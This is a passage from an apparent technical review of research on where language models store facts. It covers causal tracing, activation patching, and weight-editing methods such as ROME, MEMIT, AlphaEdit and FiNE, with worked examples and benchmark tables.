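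In GPT-2 XL, states in the lowest layers lost their effect when the feed-forward outputs were frozen, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this difference. This is stronger evidence for the role of the middle feed-forward layers than the peak alone, because it shows that the effect of the earlier states depends on those layers' computation.

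As with entity cells, the result leaves open whether these layers retrieve the fact or only identify the subject for later components to use.

Meng and colleagues favour the explanation that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts. Under their localised factual association hypothesis, each of these layers receives an input that identifies the subject and outputs remembered properties of it. The outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. The hypothesis does not attribute this recall to particular neurons.

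Meng et al. conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, partly because earlier work found that changing the order of a transformer's layers has little effect on its behaviour. If they are right, the layer that holds a fact may depend largely on chance during training. They tested the hypothesis further by using ROME to write new facts into a single layer.

Causal tracing also gives different results from integrated gradients, the attribution method used to find knowledge neurons. When Meng and colleagues applied integrated gradients to hidden states on the same prompts, the high scores were scattered and did not show the importance of the last subject token or the role of the middle layers.

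### How many layers at once

Meng and colleagues obtained the figures of 6.6 and 1.6 points by restoring ten adjacent layers together, because restoring a single feed-forward or attention output had a generally negligible effect. A result plotted at layer *l* covers layers *l* − 4 to *l* + 5, so the feed-forward peak at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22.

Restoring ten layers at a time makes it hard to tell which layer matters. If layer 17 alone produced the effect, every window from the one plotted at layer 12 to the one plotted at layer 21 would contain it, and the plot would show a band ten layers wide. Each window also contains about a fifth of the model's neurons, since the model has 48 layers. The 8.7-point effect comes from restoring a single state, but that state accumulates the outputs of all the layers up to that point, so it can't isolate one layer's contribution either.

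*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested whether the windows also exaggerate the effect. Zhang and Nanda restored the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL individually, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring those layers together. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak from restoring them together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak from the sums. Restoring single layers gave a weak peak at layer 15.

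Part of the excess could come from measuring probability. If five layers each added 1 to the log-odds of "Seattle", which started at −3, restoring one layer would raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.12, and five such gains would add up to 0.36. Restoring all five together would raise the log-odds to 2 and the probability to 0.88, a gain of 0.83. The joint effect would be more than twice the sum, although no layer depended on any other. But Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% with other measures too, so this can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the layers may perform a computation jointly, or that restoring several at once keeps corrupted information from passing between them.

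If restoring activations across a window of layers recovers the answer, this shows that those layers are enough together, but it is not evidence that any single layer, let alone a single neuron, would be enough.

### Changing the corruption and the score

Zhang and Nanda compared hiding the subject with random noise to replacing it with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Replacement gives the model an ordinary sentence with a different answer. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored five feed-forward layers at a time. GPT-2 XL had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely noticeable one with replacement. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

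One possible reason is that noise puts the model into states it never enters on real text. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in a different task, where GPT-2 Small must choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. Certain attention heads (separate parts of an attention layer) normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name, but with noise they split it between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that influence them fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

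The two methods also remove different information. Noise can hide that the Eiffel Tower is a landmark in a European city, while replacing it with the Colosseum preserves this information. A restored state might therefore score well under noise because it provides information about the kind of answer needed. Under replacement, it has to supply what distinguishes Paris from Rome, so replacement is a better test of one particular fact.

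Meng and colleagues had tried other kinds of noise and found smaller effects that were still large enough to trace. Noise of one standard deviation did too little damage to be useful. These checks show that the pattern does not depend on one noise distribution, but they do not test whether it depends on using noise at all. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the original result is an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. They recommend replacement where a suitable substitute exists.

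The choice of score matters as well. Instead of the probability of "Paris", an experimenter can measure the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". This ignores any component that raises both cities equally. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the tokens in the middle of the name:

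| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A value above 1 means that the last token has the larger total. Under noise, using a different score reverses the conclusion. The evidence that the last subject token is the decisive position is therefore weaker than the original plots suggest.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of score to compare the true answer with a false one, such as "Virginia" with "Milan" for the location of Virginia State Route 33. It traces mixture-of-experts models, in which a feed-forward layer consists of several smaller networks and only some of them process each token. Tracing an expert is more precise than tracing a whole layer, but an expert still contains many neurons.

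### Common-sense statements

The usual tracing experiment also tests only one kind of knowledge. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to commonsense statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" and "Furnishings make noise", which GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL had to judge true or false. Without training on this task, the models did poorly and tracing found no causal pattern. After fine-tuning, tracing found clear effects at the subject, verb and object.

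If a model is close to guessing, noise can barely lower its accuracy, so restoring activations can recover little. The missing pattern in the original models therefore isn't evidence that common sense is spread throughout them. The pattern that appeared after fine-tuning doesn't show where the knowledge was beforehand either, since the extra training may have created the computation that tracing found.

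The effects at three positions show how much the result depends on the question. Gupta and colleagues corrupted the subject, verb and object in separate tests, and judging whether soil absorbs oil requires all three words. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject in nearly all their tests, so the missing information was about the subject and no effect could appear before its name. Their experiment was therefore likely to find an important site somewhere in the name, though its design did not require the effect to peak in the middle layers.

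### Recall in several stages

Restoring a state shows that it can lead to the answer, but not how the answer gets from there to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues (2023) examined this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" first measures what the model's state contains at the last token of the subject. It converts the state into scores for words, takes the top 50, and counts how many appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top words include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share of top words found in the passages rises through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduces this share by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention layers reduces it by less than 30%. The paper calls this stage subject enrichment, because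 the model seems to gather many facts about the subject at once, including ones that aren't needed to complete the prompt.

This supports Meng and colleagues' account, but with a larger role for early layers. The early layers might still only identify Iron Man, with later layers adding the details. Reading words from intermediate states is also only approximate, particularly in early layers.

In the last stage, once the relation has reached the last token, attention extracts the answer. For 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer added to the last token a vector whose top word was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer's average rank in the subject's state was only about 1,000th, so the attention layers were not simply copying the most prominent word.

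Some of the associations were stored in the weights of the attention heads. In 30.2% of these extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head's weights linked a subject token directly to the answer. In GPT-2 XL these links were spread over 150 heads. This counts against any claim that facts are stored only in feed-forward layers, and therefore against searching for them only in those layers' neurons.

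Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, divided the final stage further. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b and measured how much each component adds directly to the score of each possible answer. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution at the last token:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
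- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both.
- Feed-forward layers promote many answers that fit the relation.

The correct answer can score highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score. Suppose the subject adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation adds 2 to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" ends with 4 and the others with 2. If these are the only three candidates, "Italy" has a probability of 0.79. With the subject's contribution alone, it would tie with "Rome" at 0.47.

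Subject heads contribute even when their information is irrelevant. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote the right answer without containing information about the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest relation heads, performance did not fall on average, which indicates that the heads' output depends little on the subject. Preliminary results suggested that it depends more on the subject in larger models.

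In this account, no single component has to store the link between the Colosseum and Italy in a form that answers the question. A component can strongly affect the answer by promoting countries in general, much like the general-purpose neurons that researchers using attribution can mistake for stored facts. However, the dataset was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten.

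### More than one route to the answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how many layers must process the subject's name before the model can answer. They tested two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 prompts each.

For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", researchers copied the state at the name after a given layer into all later layers, which prevented any further processing of the name, and checked whether the model still answered "German". The earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly was, on average, layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. Both are earlier than the peak in GPT-2 XL, but that peak is the layer with the largest effect, while this test finds the first sufficient layer. Most entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 0 to 5, which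 also fits such early processing.

Next they looked for layers that the name's activations could skip. They passed the output of one layer directly to a later one, and filled the layers in between with states from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers weren't needed. They repeated this, making the longest possible jump each time, until they had a path of layers that was enough to produce the answer.

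The paths averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial word vectors as one step. Almost all included more than one layer. In Qwen, 78.6% of paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in LLaMA, where most facts used every layer up to the end of the path.

When Hochman and colleagues kept the state at the end of the path in all later layers but replaced the earlier states with ones from the other prompt, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56.1%. Later tokens evidently use the name's states at several layers, so the account in which they read a single enriched state is too simple for many facts.

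The researchers then let the search use deeper layers, and found a different sufficient path for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer, averaging 9.5 steps in LLaMA and 10.5 in Qwen, and ended around layers 14 and 18 respectively. The search was greedy, taking the longest jump available at each step without checking every combination, so it could have missed others. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with an earlier state of the same name instead of states from another prompt, the average endpoint in LLaMA moved from layer 13.9 to layer 17.7, but the lengths of the paths hardly changed.

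These results are evidence against the idea that each fact has one necessary layer. But they concern whole layers, including both the attention and feed-forward parts, so they do not show how many neurons within a layer take part. A path through six layers could in principle depend on a few neurons in each. In most of the prompts, the relation also comes before the name. LLaMA has already processed "mother tongue" when it reaches "Merkel", so its state there may contain an answer about her language instead of a general collection of facts about her.

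Hochman and colleagues also caution that the model may not normally use the alternative paths. An intervention can force information through layers that would otherwise contribute little. The same caution applies to causal tracing, because a restored state may produce the right answer by a route the model does not normally use.

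## Rewriting weights: from image generators to language models

Causal tracing doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't show whether a fact can be edited. Meng and colleagues tested that with ROME, taking its central formula from a paper on image generators. The formula is the closest technical link between the two fields. It works on a whole layer at once, with no special role for individual units or neurons.

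### Changing a rule in an image generator

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) aimed to change what a generator draws in all its pictures, instead of retouching them one at a time. In one example, a user copies a rider's helmet, pastes it onto a horse's head in a single picture and marks a few other horses' heads. The edited generator then puts hats on horses in new pictures, including horses of other types and in other poses.

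The method treats one convolutional layer as an associative memory, a store that returns a value for each key. The key is the activations at one position, one number per incoming channel. The value is the small patch of activations that the layer produces from that key. In a layer with 512 incoming channels, 256 outgoing channels and a 3 × 3 window, the key has 512 numbers and the value has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304. The layer's weights, arranged as a matrix *W*, turn the key *k* into the value *v* = *Wk*. The same key tends to match similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, so giving it a new value changes all of those places.

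The simplest memory of this kind has keys of length 1 that are all perpendicular. Adding up the products *v_i k_iᵀ* gives a matrix that returns every value exactly, because the terms for the other keys are zero. A layer with 512 inputs has room for only 512 such keys. With more keys, exact retrieval is generally impossible, and the best matrix minimises the total squared error.

Bau and colleagues then asked how to replace one value while adding as little error as possible to the others. The solution changes the weights along a single direction, which depends on the chosen key and on how common the other keys are. Real convolutional layers include nonlinear steps, so they fixed this direction and used gradient descent to find the rest of the change.

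They tested the method on a StyleGAN2 generator of churches by turning domes into pointed spires. Across 10,000 pictures, 92% of the dome pixels became spires, and the rest of the picture changed by only 0.02 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. Fine-tuning all the generator's weights converted 41% of the dome pixels and changed the rest of the picture by 0.36. Retraining the same layer without restricting the direction of the change converted 81% and changed the rest by 0.29. Restricting the change to one layer was therefore not enough, and most of the precision came from also restricting it to one direction. Other edits worked less well. An edit to turn domes into trees converted only 49% of the dome pixels, and one to add smiles to portraits raised the share of smiling faces from 78% to 84%.

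Bau and colleagues also compared this kind of edit with switching off units. The church generator sometimes draws imitation watermarks like those on stock photographs in its training data. The researchers marked the watermarks in ten pictures and found the 60 units that best matched them. The table gives the number of visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures.

| Change to the generator | Middle of the picture | Bottom of the picture |
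|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units at zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units at zero | 0 | 4 |
| One direction changed in one layer | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 60 units also began to distort the churches, while the single-direction edit left them mostly unchanged. The comparison slightly favours the edit, because zeroing 30 units had already removed the watermark from the picture used as its target. Still, the result shows that a set of units is not always the best description of what an image generator has learned, even for a visible pattern.

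Another experiment comes closer to editing a fact because it changed a link between two things. In a generator of kitchens, adding a window to a wall also adds reflections to shiny tabletops. Bau and colleagues collected 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether they had bright windows, and swapped the bright and dim reflections. An edit along one direction in one layer then reversed the rule, so that adding a window made the reflections weaker. *GAN Dissection* had found units for windows, but finding a window unit doesn't by itself show how a window affects reflections on a table.

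*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) extends the approach from image generators to image classifiers, for example to make a network treat wooden wheels like ordinary ones.

### The same update in a feed-forward layer

ROME applies the idea to *W_proj*, the second matrix of a feed-forward layer. The key *k* is the activations of all the layer's neurons at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is what the layer adds to the residual stream at that token. Because *W_proj* acts linearly, an exact formula gives the change to the matrix once the new key and value are known.

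Meng and colleagues found the key for the Space Needle by putting 50 short random texts in front of the name and averaging the neuron activations at its last token. They then used gradient descent to find the new value, an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes it as a tower.

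The derivation starts from a matrix *K* whose columns are the old keys and a matrix *V* whose columns are their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left *W* with the smallest possible squared error, which means that

$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

The edited matrix *Ŵ* should also keep this error as small as possible, but it must return the new value *v\** for the key *k\**. Adding the requirement *Ŵk\** = *v\** with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, which is a vector, gives

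$$\hat{W} K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Let *C* = *KKᵀ*, which records how strongly, and how often together, the neurons are active across the old keys. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes *V*:

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Multiplying by *k\** and using the requirement gives the multiplier:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

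The numerator is the difference between the new value and the layer's current output. The weight change is called rank-one because its rows are all multiples of the same vector, *u* = *C⁻¹k\**. It changes the output for any other key *k* by Λ(*u* · *k*), so it doesn't affect keys perpendicular to *u*.

Because the old values cancel, an experimenter can edit the layer without knowing what it stores. The edit requires only *C*, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. The same formula also gives the edit that least disturbs the layer's outputs for the old keys, whether or not training made those outputs the best possible ones.

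### An edit with two neurons

In a small example, a layer with two neurons returns every key unchanged, so *W* is the identity matrix. The old keys are (1, 0), which occurs twice, and (0, 1), which occurs once, so *C* has 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The edit should make the key (1, 1) return (0, 2) instead of (1, 1).

The direction is *u* = *C⁻¹k\** = (½, 1), and its dot product with the key is 3/2. The output has to change by (0, 2) − (1, 1) = (−1, 1), so Λ = (−2/3, 2/3). The edited matrix is

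$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac{1}{3} & -\tfrac{2}{3} \\ \tfrac{1}{3} & \tfrac{2}{3} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{2}{3} & -\tfrac{2}{3} \\ \tfrac{1}{3} & \tfrac{5}{3} \end{pmatrix}$$

For the key (1, 1), this returns (2/3 − 2/3, 1/3 + 5/3) = (0, 2), as required. The outputs for the old keys also change. The output for (1, 0) moves by (−1/3, 1/3), and the output for (0, 1) moves twice as far, by (−2/3, 2/3), because the formula gives more weight to the more frequent key. Ignoring frequency would move both outputs by (−½, ½) and raise the total squared error over the three old keys from 1.33 to 1.5.

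### Why the edit says nothing about single neurons

The edit in this example changed the output weights of both neurons. In a real layer, ROME changes the output weights of every neuron for which *u* isn't zero, and the key that triggers the new fact is also a pattern over the whole layer.

Suppose someone mixes the neurons' activations with a rotation and multiplies *W_proj* by the reverse rotation. The layer's outputs stay the same, but no single coordinate now corresponds to an original neuron. The keys, *C* and *u* all rotate together, so ROME's formula produces an edit with the same effect on every input. ROME would therefore work equally well whether or not individual neurons had clear meanings.

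A successful edit supports the view that a layer can store an association along directions in its activation space, but it isn't evidence for or against knowledge neurons. Meng and colleagues contrast their view of the layer with the neuron-by-neuron view, although later descriptions of ROME sometimes fail to distinguish the two.

The example also shows why a successful edit to a single neuron would prove little about where a fact was stored. Both neurons are active on the key (1, 1). An editor could leave the first neuron alone and add the whole correction (−1, 1) to the output weights of the second. The key would still return (0, 2), though the total squared error on the old keys would be 2 instead of 1.33. Changing the output weights of any neuron that is active on a key can give that key a new value, whatever the neuron did before.

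### What ROME achieved

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on zsRE, a set of questions with known answers. After editing, GPT-2 XL ranked the intended answer first for 99.8% of edited statements, up from 22.2%. Fine-tuning one layer did about as well, at 99.6%, but only 47.2% of its edits carried over to a paraphrase. ROME also did well on paraphrases, though two editors trained on zsRE data did better. The researchers learned little from the test for side effects, because its unrelated questions covered a huge range of topics and every method scored about the same as the unedited model.

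They therefore built a harder dataset, CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. An edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the true one. Each statement comes with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original object. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, the model should still place the Louvre there. The table gives percentage success rates for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 statements.

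| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that scored well in all three columns. But the paraphrase score counts any lead of the new object over the old one, however small, and the average lead was 97.9 percentage points on the edited statement and 62.7 on paraphrases.

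Editing the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues barely changed the model's answers. This doesn't by itself show that single neurons are the wrong place to edit, because the method also differs from ROME in what it writes to the weights. The knowledge-neuron edit adds a scaled word vector, while ROME searches for a vector that produces the new answer.

The new fact also appeared in free text. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted facts than text from the restricted form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent, which the scores above did not detect.

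### From one fact to thousands

Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying storage, one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches. Their method, MEMIT, drops the strict requirement that each new key return exactly its new value. It minimises the error on the old and new associations together:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

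The columns of *K₁* are the new keys, and *R* contains the difference between each new value and the layer's current output. *C₀* is the old-key matrix multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old knowledge counts. In the two-neuron example, with *C₀* equal to the earlier *C*, the key (1, 1) would now return (0.4, 1.6), which is 60% of the way to the new value, and the outputs for the old keys would change correspondingly less.

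MEMIT also spreads each fact over several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8 in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, so each layer contributes about equally. After editing a layer, the method recomputes the activations, because the change affects every later layer.

After 10,000 true facts from zsRE were written into GPT-J, each spread across six layers, the model correctly answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited questions and 0.9% on unrelated ones. A written fact can evidently work when divided among six layers, so an editor's success in one layer doesn't mean that a fact has to be in one layer.

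MEMIT wrote those facts in one batch. Errors build up when edits are made one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports the results of editing GPT-J one fact at a time with ROME and MEMIT. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT, but MEMIT's score on neighbouring facts still declined continuously.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys do not use. If *u* is perpendicular to every old key, the edit can't affect any of them. No such direction exists in the two-neuron example, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and Fang and colleagues looked for directions that the keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts hardly use. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only what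 that sample represents.

After 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA3 8B, the new CounterFact object was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of facts with AlphaEdit, 65.7% with MEMIT and 64.4% with ROME. But AlphaEdit also lowered the score on neighbouring subjects from 89.5% to 67.9%. Its protected set evidently omits many associations that an editor would want to keep.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued editing beyond that point. The table shows the percentage of all CounterFact edits made up to each point that still hold.

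| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

A score near 50% is chance level, because the test compares only two objects. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the unused directions may run out at around 5,000 edits. That doesn't explain GPT-J's recovery well, because it is hard to see why 5,000 further edits would restore thousands of earlier ones. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation.

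General ability declined too. LLaMA3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Edited models often generated incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, although a fault in the published code may explain part of this.

The method's success also depends on the model's design. It worked on Qwen2.5 3B but failed on Gemma-2 2B and Phi-3. Gemma-2 rescales each feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan think this may break the assumption that a change in the weights has a proportional effect.

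### Editing about twenty neurons

All these editors change entire matrices. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, returned to individual neurons with a method called FiNE. It ranks neurons by multiplying each one's activation at the end of the prompt by how much its output weights raise the score of the current answer. It then adds a new vector to the output weights of each of the highest-ranked neurons, about 20 per fact. FiNE uses gradient descent to find vectors that make the model produce the new answer, much as ROME searches for its new value. In LLaMA-2 7B, FiNE changes about 97,000 weights per fact, while ROME changes 45 million.

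Pan and colleagues compared it with other editors on false statements built from Wikidata. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2 as percentages. IKE, in the last row, puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt without changing any weights.

| Method | New fact | Subject under another name | Logical consequences | Reasoning from the fact | Other facts about the subject kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
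| No edit | 27.0 | 27.8 | 26.1 | 26.2 | – |
| ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 25.8 | 35.1 | 49.1 |
| FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 28.8 | 41.5 | 92.6 |
| FiNE with random neurons | 98.9 | 73.9 | 25.3 | 34.6 | 89.4 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 99.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 73.6 |

FiNE shows that an editor can write a fact by changing a handful of neurons. These needn't be the neurons that supplied the old answer. When the neurons were chosen at random, the edit still succeeded for 98.9% of facts in LLaMA-2, 85.6% in GPT-J and 100% in LLaMA-3, as one would expect from the two-neuron example. Editing random neurons also left nearly as many other facts intact, so FiNE preserves other facts mostly because of how it edits.

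Choosing the neurons did raise success, from 73.9% to 89.8%, when the prompt used another name for the subject. The chosen neurons may hold part of the fact, or they may just be active on more of the prompts that ask for it. Their output weights suggest a general role. For an actress with Indian citizenship, the top neurons in LLaMA-2 promote words such as "India" and "Indian", but nothing in their output weights is specific to the actress.

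On the LLaMA-2 test where FiNE succeeded, the older knowledge-neuron edit scored 21.3%, below the unedited model. Its failure may be due as much to the vectors it wrote as to the neurons it selected, since even random neurons can carry a new fact when gradient descent sets the vectors they write.

### Where edits fail

ROME falls furthest behind FiNE in preserving other facts about the edited subject, keeping only about half of them. In one example, Pan and colleagues changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher. After the ROME edit, the model's answer for her birthplace was a Czech town. After the FiNE edit, it was Seattle, which is correct.

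Using ROME to edit one fact about a subject can also change the model's answers about other facts, probably because ROME computes its key from text that ends with the subject's name, before the prompt mentions any relation. The layer therefore adds the new vector whenever the name appears, whether the question is about the subject's job or birthplace. CounterFact's tests for side effects do not reveal this problem because they keep the relation and change the subject.

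Reversed statements have the opposite problem, because the edit doesn't change them. Meng and colleagues found that editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as it was, so changing both takes two edits. A prompt that starts from Seattle produces a different key, and the edit has little effect on keys that are nearly perpendicular to *u*. Niu and colleagues tested edits on reversed statements and on statements in which a synonym replaces the new object, and found that edits often fail to carry over in either case.

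Editing a fact should also change whatever follows from it. If an edit gives a person a new mother, for instance, that person's maternal grandparents should change too. The benchmarks RippleEdits and MQuAKE test such consequences. The Wikidata statements in the table come from the work behind RippleEdits. ROME and FiNE each changed LLaMA-2's score on logical consequences by at most three percentage points. On questions that require reasoning from the new fact, ROME raised the score by 9 points and FiNE by 15.

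With IKE, which puts the fact and worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA-2 scored about 70% on both kinds of question. The worked examples may have inflated the scores by teaching the model how to answer, and IKE's advantage on reasoning disappeared in LLaMA-3. But GPT-J and LLaMA-2, at least, could draw many conclusions from a fact in the prompt that they did not draw when the fact was edited into their weights.

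Editing can damage more than particular answers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) studies editing in a synthetic setting and describes the harm as a shattering of the model's representations.

### A fact found, or an answer overridden

ROME chooses its new value by checking the model's final answer, so an edit could succeed even if the edited layer had never supplied the old answer, "Seattle". The edit would then only override "Seattle", and the original source of that answer would still determine the output whenever a prompt failed to trigger the edit.

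Some of these failures are stronger evidence of this kind of override than others. Unchanged reversed statements are weak evidence, because a model may store the two directions separately, so an edit could replace exactly the right association and leave the reverse untouched. Missing consequences are also ambiguous, because a model may have learned a person's mother and grandparents as separate facts rather than deriving one from the other.

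Failure on synonyms is harder to explain away. If the edit had changed what the model represents about the subject, the wording of the new object should matter little. An edit that works only for the exact word looks more like an increase in that word's probability.

Meng and colleagues aimed to change only the link between the tower and its city, but ROME also affects other facts about the same subject. The edit often seems to alter the model's whole representation of the subject, which is more like changing the label that an entity cell writes than replacing one entry in a list of facts.

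The damage from thousands of edits doesn't show whether facts are localised either, because ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all change the output weights of many neurons at once. They would disturb other facts even if each fact had originally had its own neuron. To show that the edited layer had held the old fact, an experimenter would have to remove the layer's contribution without writing a replacement. If the model could then no longer produce "Seattle" however the prompt was phrased, but still identified the Space Needle as a tower, the layer would be a much better candidate for where the fact had been stored.

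## Whether the located site is the best place to edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer that ROME edits, reasoning that if tracing finds where a fact is, editing there should work better than editing elsewhere. Researchers often also infer the reverse, that a successful edit confirms they found the right place. Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing only on averages over many facts. Two such averages can peak in similar layers even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it.

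Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact.

### Tracing and editing the same fact

They worked mainly with GPT-J, which has 28 layers. From a tenth of CounterFact they kept the 652 facts that the model completed correctly, so that there was some knowledge to locate. They restored feed-forward outputs five layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

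$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

They then used ROME to write a false object for each fact, at layer 6 (the default for GPT-J) and at eight other layers from 1 to 28. The rewrite score is the false object's gain in probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}}}{1-P_{\text{before}}}$$

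Suppose a model gives the right country for a lake a probability of 0.80, and noise lowers this to 0.10. Restoring the layers around 17 raises it to 0.66, which recovers 0.56 of the lost 0.70, a tracing effect of 0.80. Restoring the layers around 6 raises it only to 0.17, an effect of 0.10. Editing layer 17 to make the model name another country raises that country's probability from 0.02 to 0.90, a rewrite score of 0.90. The same edit at layer 6 raises it to 0.99, a score of 0.99. Layer 6 is therefore the better place to edit, even though the tracing effect peaks at layer 17.

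One such fact would prove little. But suppose a second fact, about a river, has the opposite trace and the same edit scores:

| Fact and layer | Tracing effect | Rewrite score |
|---|---|---|
| Lake, layer 6 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Lake, layer 17 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| River, layer 6 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| River, layer 17 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The layer now predicts the rewrite score perfectly, and the tracing effect doesn't predict it at all.

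At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but edits within that range still changed those facts.

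The figure of 94.7% overstates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28, so most of the variance probably comes from failures there. Those edits fail because ROME changes the model's state at the subject's last token, and after the final layer there is no attention left to carry the change to the end of the prompt. Nearly all edits at the other layers succeed, which leaves little variation for any measure to predict.

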